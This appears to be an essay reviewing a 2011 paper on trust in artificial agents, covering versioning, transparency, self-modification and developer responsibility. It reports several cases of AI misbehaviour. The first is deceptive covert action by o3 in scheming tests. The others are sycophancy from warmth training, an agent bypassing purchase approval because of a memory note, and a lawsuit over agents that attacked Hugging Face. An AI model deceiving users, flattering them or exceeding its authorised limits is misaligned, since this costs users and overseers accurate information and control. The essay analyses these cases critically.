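A track record is useful only if the trustor knows which agent produced it. Suppose version 1 of a shopping agent has succeeded in 980 of 1,000 purchases, and its developer replaces it with version 2, which succeeds in 8 of its first 10. The pooled success rate is 988 in 1,010, or 97.8%, which meets the threshold of 0.92 from the earlier example, but version 2's own rate of 80% does not. If version 2 continues to succeed 80% of the time, the pooled rate will not fall to 92% until version 2 has attempted 500 purchases and failed in about 100 of them.

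The drop deserves attention, because an agent with a true success rate of 98% would fail at least twice in ten purchases only about 1.6% of the time. But ten purchases are not many, and version 2 may have been unlucky.

Discarding the old record whenever the version number changes would waste evidence and let a developer escape a bad record by releasing version 3. One compromise is to count each old purchase as a fraction of a new one. If the fraction is one hundredth, the combined rate is 89% and version 2 fails, but if it is one twentieth, the rate is 95% and version 2 passes. The right fraction depends on how much the developer changed. Nearly all of the old record remains relevant if only the layout of the receipts is new, and perhaps hardly any if the agent runs on a different language model. Grodzinsky and colleagues ask when an agent becomes a different one, but they do not offer a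 rule.

On today's web, it is often hard to tell even which version of an agent one is dealing with. The robots.txt standard allows letters, hyphens and underscores but no digits in the name a file uses for a crawler, so a site owner cannot readily admit version 1 and exclude version 2. xAI's fetcher identifies itself as an ordinary browser, and Chen and colleagues saw it use 7,774 addresses for 8,286 requests. They also note that since 1 December 2026 Google has routed requests for one of its older models, gemini-2.5-flash, to a different model. Google had announced this change.

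Several proposals would make such changes visible. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) recommends that agents declare their system and version with every web request, with a cryptographic signature to prevent impersonation. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds a hash, a short code calculated from the model that changes whenever the model does. If a regulator had approved only version 2.1 and an operator secretly ran version 3.0-beta, the mismatch would expose the switch. *Traxia* (2026), a design for scientific publishing by AI agents, gives each agent a version history that nobody can alter unnoticed. A trustor would need such a history to separate the 1,000 purchases from the 10. None of these identifiers measures how much an agent's behaviour has changed, since a hash changes whether the model is slightly adjusted or completely replaced.

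Grodzinsky and colleagues also ask whether the people who trust an agent should be told when it changes, and whether there will always be an effective way to tell them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* addresses part of this question by recommending that developers signal material changes to a model, such as fine-tuning, so that others check the agent's credentials again. This would help a program that verifies credentials, but a person chatting with the agent would still need someone to explain what had changed.

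Standards are at an early stage. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues published a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. It drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *AI Identity*, a survey published in April 2026, found no technical standard that covered the whole process of delegating work to an agent.

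### Reliability

Grodzinsky and colleagues expect agents to become less reliable as they become more sophisticated, because larger and more complex programs tend to contain more faults. But complexity can also make an agent more useful or more pleasant to deal with, so developers have reasons to add it. The authors add that an agent's apparent autonomy may hide its developers' role but does not reduce their responsibility.

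AI search agents show how faults arise when several components work together. Such an agent fetches a page, converts it into text, perhaps stores a copy, and then answers from it. Chen and colleagues found that xAI's agent read only the first half megabyte of a long page without telling the user, and that agents could keep answering from an outdated copy for 30 minutes to a day or more. If an agent gives a buyer the wrong price for a car, she cannot tell whether the error came from the dealer's page, the retrieval or the language model.

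A more complex agent can be more reliable, though. The language models of 2026 are much more complex than the chatbots of 2011 and answer far more questions correctly. The argument for simplicity works better when two agents do the same job equally well, because the simpler one has less that can go wrong and is easier to check.

### Transparency and traceability

The paper argues for transparency with the example of a refused loan. An agent decides on loans using patterns it found in data from a deep recession. Suppose it learned that builders often default, because so many of them lost their jobs then. It may keep refusing builders after the economy has recovered. A builder who knows the criterion can object that it is out of date, but he has little to argue with if nobody can explain the decision. In the worst case, the agent's decision is final. Grodzinsky and colleagues are especially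 uneasy about agents that revise their own criteria in this way. They argue that people should have access to the criteria and processes behind an agent's decisions, and should not trust systems in which these are hidden.

They ask for "transparency at best and traceability at least". Traceability means that somebody can investigate a disputed decision afterwards, to find out what went wrong and correct an injustice. The bank would have to keep the loan application, the data the agent used and the exact version of the agent. Part of the NIST project has a similar aim. Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* describes logs that would connect an agent's action to the human who authorized it. The builder could learn from such a log who was responsible, but not why the agent refused him.

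Companies may object that the details are trade secrets. In its discussion of dealings between agents, "Developing artificial agents worthy of trust" proposes disclosing such details to designated third parties, such as regulators or consultants. The European Commission now has a comparable role. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. These powers are stronger than anything in the 2011 proposal, but they concern models as a whole. The builder would still need someone to examine his case, and would have to trust that person's judgement of material he could not see.

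Grodzinsky and colleagues also claim that software, because it is formal, can be transparent in a way that people cannot. This is plainly true of a program with written rules, because an engineer can find the line that made it refuse a loan. A large neural network is equally formal, since an engineer can read every number in it and repeat every calculation, but the criterion for refusing a loan isn't written on any line.

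Researchers can recover some of what such a network is doing. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku reached its answers. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers reported that their technique gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An agent's own explanation can therefore be wrong, and its developers may not be able to give a better one.

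People also misreport their reasons, and software is easier to test. The bank can rerun the builder's application with only his occupation changed, which it could not do with a loan officer who remembered the first attempt. Comparing the two results shows whether his occupation affected the decision, even if nobody can follow the calculation. So the paper's claim holds for accessing the system and experimenting on it, but much less well for understanding it.

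### Honesty in the agent and in its designer

Treating honesty as a trait of the designer made good sense in 2011, when a false statement from a sales program was either written by somebody or caused by a fault in the program. Not all researchers have followed the paper on this point. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, cite a list of five elements of trustworthiness that includes benevolence and ethical integrity as well as competence, reliability and transparency.

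A finding from 2025 is hard to fit into the 2011 paper's division. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, tested language models for covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's model o3 acted covertly about 13% of the time in situations designed to bring out such behaviour. Training aimed at the problem cut the rate to 0.4%. OpenAI presumably did not want a deceptive model, but training can produce deceptive behaviour that no designer wrote or intended. People therefore cannot conclude that an agent is honest just because its designers are.

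A developer has to test an agent specifically for deception, because a model could complete most of its tasks and mislead people about the rest. This is true even if one defends the paper by calling deception a failure of reliability, on the grounds that a model that misleads its users is not doing its job. That defence avoids suggesting that the model has a character, but honesty in this behavioural sense still belongs on the list of an agent's attributes. The designer's honesty matters too, because somebody has to decide what to do with the test results.

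### Human-like agents

Grodzinsky and colleagues warn that making robots more like people, which designers often assume will increase trust, may backfire because human-like features can make an agent less reliable and less transparent. They accept that adaptability is useful in people but note that it can also make people capricious, and they would prefer agents to be "boringly predictable".

An experiment with language models supports the worry about reliability. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals on tasks where accuracy mattered. They were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user expressed sadness. Other training methods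 might make models warmer without reducing accuracy, but a developer who adds warmth has good reason to measure accuracy again.

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf expect people's trust to decline eventually as such agents let them down. In *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, Masotti fears that people will keep trusting them. Signs of compassion and guilt are useful evidence of whether a human can be trusted. A stranded driver would rather accept help from a stranger who seems concerned than from one with a blank face, and experiments have found that people forgive more readily when an apology conveys guilt. Chatbots produce such signs easily, and Masotti argues that users will interpret them as they would in a person, although the signs do not come from concern or remorse.

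The argument is philosophical, and the experiments on compassion and guilt it draws on mostly concern trust between people, so it does not establish how often chatbot users are misled. The mechanism is still plausible. If a human salesman apologises with evident shame for missing the crash damage, the buyer has some reason to think he will check the records next time. The same apology from the dealer's artificial sales agent gives her almost no reason to think so, unless somebody has also changed how the agent uses those records.

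## What developers are obliged to do

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf had argued for developers' responsibility before they wrote about trust. In *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), they asked whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for its behaviour. They were answering Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, who had argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a program can be a moral agent, meaning a source of good or evil actions, even without free will, mental states or responsibility.

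### The user's view and the designer's view

Both papers use the idea of a level of abstraction, the set of features that somebody chooses to observe. A buyer may describe a used car by its price and previous owners, while a mechanic may describe it by the state of its engine. For Floridi and Sanders, whether something is an agent also depends on the level, because an agent must be adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which it moves from one state to another.

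Menace, a matchbox machine that Donald Michie built to play noughts and crosses, shows why the level matters. It has about 300 boxes, one for each position in which it may have to move, and the coloured beads in each box stand for the possible moves. The operator draws a bead at random from the box for the current position. If Menace loses, the operator removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw he adds one bead of the same colour for each move, and after a win, three. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

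Menace adapts at the level of someone who watches only the games, because they see its way of playing change. Someone who can also see the boxes and the instructions sees bead counts changing under a fixed rule. At that level nothing adapts, and Menace does not count as an agent.

Grodzinsky and colleagues distinguish the user's level, LoA1, from the designer's level, LoA2, where a table controls the agent. According to *Why We Should Be Careful When Developing AA* (2020), a student's summary of their article, each action at LoA2 is a step from one state, including any new input, to another. A table can list these steps, much as Menace's boxes list its moves. The agent can never change an unmodifiable table, but it can change some entries in a modifiable table and any entry in a fully modifiable one.

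Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf conclude that an agent with an unmodifiable table is not a moral agent and that its designer bears full responsibility for what it does. An agent with a fully modifiable table might learn and act with enough apparent intention to meet Floridi and Sanders's conditions for moral agency. Even then, its designer would keep strong moral responsibility.

This conclusion conflicts with Floridi and Sanders less than it may seem, because they separate moral agency from responsibility and do not claim that a program relieves its designer of blame. They could also reply that the user's level is as legitimate as the designer's. But the designer's level is better for deciding who should answer for an agent, because the designer, unlike the user, can see the table.

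A harder objection is that learning may open a "responsibility gap". If nobody can understand how an agent reached its decision, perhaps nobody can fairly be blamed for it. In *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* (2017), Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman argue that any such gap would come from people's decisions to release agents without knowing how they will behave, not from the complexity of the technology. Their argument is convincing about the decision to release, but it does not show that a developer is as much to blame for a fault the agent acquired later as for one the developer wrote. Grodzinsky and colleagues allow for that difference by calling the designer's responsibility "full" for an agent with an unmodifiable table but only "strong" for one that learns.

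### Explicit criteria and fair indicators

In the 2011 paper, Grodzinsky and colleagues apply the difference between the tables to trust. They think it reasonable to have more confidence in an agent with a fixed program than in one that can change its program after release. If two shopping agents have each succeeded in 47 of 50 purchases, a user who sees only these records cannot tell which of them might change its own program. The agent's developer can tell, and so has duties that the user could not carry out.

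One obligation is to make the agent's criteria for trusting explicit, at least at the start. Human trust depends partly on what psychologists call dispositional trust, a general readiness to trust that people develop over a lifetime. Grodzinsky and colleagues doubted that programmers could reproduce this with the techniques of the time, so developers have to choose indicators instead. They hope psychologists and philosophers will also learn something about trust between people from records of which choices succeed.

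Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf give the example of an agent that buys goods on the web and should consider a seller's reliability as well as the price. Suppose one seller charges £40 for a spare part and delivers 99% of orders, while another charges £36 and delivers 85%. If the buyer loses the money when a part fails to arrive, each part that arrives costs £40.40 on average from the first seller and £42.35 from the second, so the agent should choose the first. If the second seller refunds every failed order, each part that arrives costs £36, and the agent should choose the second seller unless the delay matters.

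The calculation does not specify how the agent should estimate reliability. The agent could use each seller's own delivery record. It could also mark down a punctual seller because other sellers in the same district are often late, which might improve its predictions on average and still be unfair to the punctual seller. Grodzinsky and colleagues recognise that the choice involves justice and fairness, but they do not list acceptable indicators. One workable test is whether a seller could improve the score by behaving better, which would allow the use of delivery records but not postcodes.

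A developer who builds a shopping agent on a language model can write the criteria as instructions in plain English. This makes the criteria explicit to a reader, but the developer has to test the agent to find out how much each one affects its choices.

### Testing and the argument against self-modifying agents

Developers of an unmodifiable agent can set its parameters and test them before release. Grodzinsky and colleagues ask how anybody could rely on more than the initial parameters of a modifiable agent. Their argument is roughly as follows. Tests before release examine the program the developer releases, but an agent that later rewrites itself becomes a different program. The developer cannot foresee all the circumstances that will prompt such changes, and so cannot test every program the agent might become. The original tests therefore stop supporting trust in the agent, unless something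 it cannot alter limits the changes.

Even a small amount of freedom can create the problem. An agent that can switch 20 features on or off has 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible versions. If each version took an hour to test, a thousand computers would need about six weeks to test them all. With 40 features, they would need about 125,000 years. An agent that can write new code has no fixed list of versions to test.

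Safeguards can reduce how much developers have to test. A shopping agent may one day rewrite a £500 spending limit in its own code, but if the bank refuses any larger payment, the limit applies to every version of the agent, and testers can concentrate on the bank's check. Each safeguard covers only the harm that somebody anticipated, though, and the bank cannot stop the agent from lying to a seller. Grodzinsky and colleagues add that even "protected" safeguards may be vulnerable to later changes. They want developers to severely limit any self-modification that could affect behaviour, and suggest it may be best to avoid self-modifying agents altogether.

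The case for avoiding self-modification altogether is weaker than the case for limiting it. A developer could let an agent propose changes to itself but apply each one only after it passes the tests. The agent would improve more slowly, but people would always deal with a tested version. The argument still counts against changes that take effect without testing.

Fixed programs also meet situations that nobody tested, because the world changes. The loan agent that learned from a recession to refuse builders would predictably keep refusing them until somebody updated it. An agent that adapted might correct the mistake by itself. Grodzinsky and colleagues accept that adaptability has benefits but judge them too small to justify the "enormous risks", especially when the developer understands the process poorly and users cannot easily notice it. They support this judgement with examples rather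 than measurements, so it is stronger for an agent that decides on loans than for one that recommends films.

### Adaptation within limits

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf conclude that agents should be "boringly predictable", but their definition of an agent requires adaptation. Taken strictly, this implies that the safest program would not be an agent at all. Their definition partly resolves this, because it counts a change in a single variable as adaptation. A shopping agent that updates each seller's success ratio adapts in this sense, and its developer can still predict exactly how it will respond to the next failed delivery.

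The size of a change to an agent's program is a poor guide to the size of its effect. An agent that lowers its trustworthiness threshold from 0.92 to 0.10 has changed a single variable but will now trust almost anybody, while rewriting the code that prints receipts would matter to hardly anyone. It would be better to ask what range of behaviour a change makes possible. Grodzinsky and colleagues come close to this when they write that an agent is far more predictable if its possible adaptations are strictly limited.

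The 2008 paper suggests another solution. Menace adapts at the level of somebody watching a tournament, although its designer sees one fixed rule. An agent can likewise learn a user's preferences through steps that each follow a rule its developer has tested. That would satisfy the definition at the user's level and keep the agent predictable at the designer's.

### Neural networks and changes after release

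Grodzinsky and colleagues also want limits on neural networks, based on a duty to protect the public. Their reasons, given in passing, are that adaptive systems such as neural networks are hard to verify and that a network's decision about a loan may be hard or impossible to explain. Developers have not followed this advice. The leading agents of 2026 run on large language models, which are neural networks, because no other method has produced programs that can do so many kinds of work.

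A developer can freeze a neural network's parameters before release, and then the argument about later changes does not apply to the network, though the worry about explanation still does. How far that argument applies to an agent built on such a network depends on what changes and who can test the change before it takes effect.

When a developer replaces or retrains a model, the old tests no longer support trust in the new version, but the developer can test that version before anybody uses it. The argument therefore allows updates but requires new tests. It would apply more directly if models began to update themselves, and they already help to build their successors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as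 fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that AI's help with the research probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. People still decide whether to release each model, but faster progress may leave them less time to test it.

Stored memory is a less obvious case. An agent may save notes during one task and read them during the next, while its network stays the same. This resembles a change in a variable, but a note in plain English can work like an instruction. Suppose a shopping agent records that its user dislikes being asked to approve purchases, and later buys a £400 part without asking. Tests with an empty memory would not have revealed this. The developer can test the agent with many sample notes and put the approval rule where no note can override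 it. The argument therefore applies partly to stored memory, and it applies more strongly the more the notes can change the agent's behaviour.

The developer's obligation applies in full to an agent whose network keeps learning from its interactions after release. Each interaction may alter the weights that determine its behaviour, so the agent can become a different one without a programmer rewriting any code. The developer would have to restrict this learning or test its results before they took effect.

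The argument about fixed networks assumes that developers can test a program that stays the same. Such testing has become harder too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report for METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measure the length of tasks, mostly in software, by the time a skilled person would need. The length that a model completes half the time now doubles about every 3.6 months, a roughly tenfold increase in a year. Public models reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers.

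They also find that capabilities are getting harder to measure, partly because timing one skilled person on each of 50 such tasks would take 1,350 hours. Users also need to know how a model will behave, which these tests don't measure. But a developer who is unsure what a model can do will struggle to decide which kinds of misbehaviour to test for. A fixed program is easier to test than a changing one, but the most capable models may be too hard to test thoroughly even when they are fixed.

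### The Rules and foreseeable harm

The duties of 2011 fall mainly on the people who build agents. Miller also led a group effort, begun in March 2010, to write principles of responsibility for everybody involved with computing artifacts, including their users. The result is known as "the Rules". Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2012), in *Moral Responsibility for Computing Artifacts*, applied them to trust, by which time more than 50 people from nine countries had signed. In paraphrase, the five Rules are:

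1. People who design, develop or deploy an artifact are morally responsible for it and for its foreseeable effects. They share this responsibility with others who do the same or who knowingly use the artifact as part of a sociotechnical system.
2. Sharing responsibility does not reduce anybody's part in it. Each person answers for the effects that he or she could reasonably foresee.
3. People who knowingly use an artifact are responsible for that use.
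4. People can build or use an artifact responsibly only if they make a reasonable effort to consider the sociotechnical systems around it.
5. People who design, develop, deploy, promote or evaluate an artifact should not deceive users about it, its foreseeable effects or the systems around it, whether openly or by implication.

In the used-car case, the second Rule means that the sales agent's developer and the dealer cannot each excuse themselves by blaming the other. The first Rule involves trust among the developers, between developers and users, and between users and what the paper calls the "penumbra", the other people whom the artifact may affect. A cyclist who might be hit by a badly repaired car belongs to the penumbra, even though she has never visited the dealer's website. Because the Rules require developers and users to be trustworthy towards society as a whole, Grodzinsky and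 colleagues also examine trust at a third level of abstraction, that of society. They had already used this level in earlier work, alongside those of the user and the designer.

Users have duties too. According to the 2012 paper, someone who wants to use an artifact for an unintended purpose ought to ask its developers first. This seems practical for a hospital that adapts a delivery robot, but much less so for the millions of people who try new things with a chatbot. The authors also find it ironic that most software developers disclaim all warranties, even for intended uses.

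The 2012 paper concentrates on trust between people and treats artifacts as a medium for that trust, whereas the 2011 paper allowed the agent itself to be the trustee. This shift makes it easier to say who is responsible for a failure. It also brings the authors closer to critics such as Ryan, who hold that people should trust a system's makers and only rely on the system.

The word "foreseeable" in the Rules need not excuse the developers of a self-modifying agent, even if nobody can foresee what the agent will become. A developer who cannot foresee a particular harm may still foresee that an unpredictable agent with access to people's money is likely to do some harm. If developers answered only for the particular harms they could foresee, they might escape responsibility by building the least predictable agent possible. Johnson and Noorman's point about the decision to release applies here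 too.

A current lawsuit raises a similar question. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by agents running on OpenAI's experimental models. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI knew these models "do not behave predictably". On this reasoning, the models' unpredictability is a ground for holding the company responsible. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Even if that is true, it does not settle whether the company should have foreseen the danger. The state still has to prove its allegations.

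The dispute also shows a gap in the 2011 paper's advice, which concentrates on what agents do after release, whereas these models were still being tested. To test an agent for dangerous behaviour, developers have to give it some opportunity to behave dangerously, so they need safeguards during testing as well as after release.

### When developers deceive

The fifth Rule forbids deception, and the 2012 paper links honesty to trust with the case of an Intel chip that made errors when dividing certain numbers. Intel at first said the fault was extremely unlikely and would be expensive to fix. Under pressure from engineers, it admitted the error and replaced the chips for free, which Grodzinsky and colleagues say restored trust in the company.

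Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf later considered possible exceptions in *Developing Automated Deceptions and the Impact on Trust* (2015). They ask what deception is, when a developer may use it, and whether people are right to trust a technology because it has enchanted them. The 2011 paper had already mentioned deception as a way to encourage trust and contrasted it with earning trust honestly.

Pacific Standard's *How Should We Program Computers to Deceive?* describes cases that test a general ban on deception. Researchers have experimented with rehabilitation robots that report less force than a patient is exerting, so that she pushes past what she believes she can do. The computer scientist Eytan Adar and two colleagues at Microsoft Research call a deception benevolent if it benefits the user, and malevolent if it benefits the system's owner at the user's expense. By this standard, the robot's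 false reading is benevolent, though a patient might reasonably want to agree to it in advance.

Adar's example from 1960s telephone networks is harder to classify. When the switching equipment misdialled, engineers let the call go through to the wrong number. Most callers assumed they had made the mistake, hung up and dialled again. This spared them an error message but hid the network's failures from the people judging its reliability. If callers blame themselves for three misdialled calls in a hundred, they will think the network handled all 100 correctly when it handled only 97.
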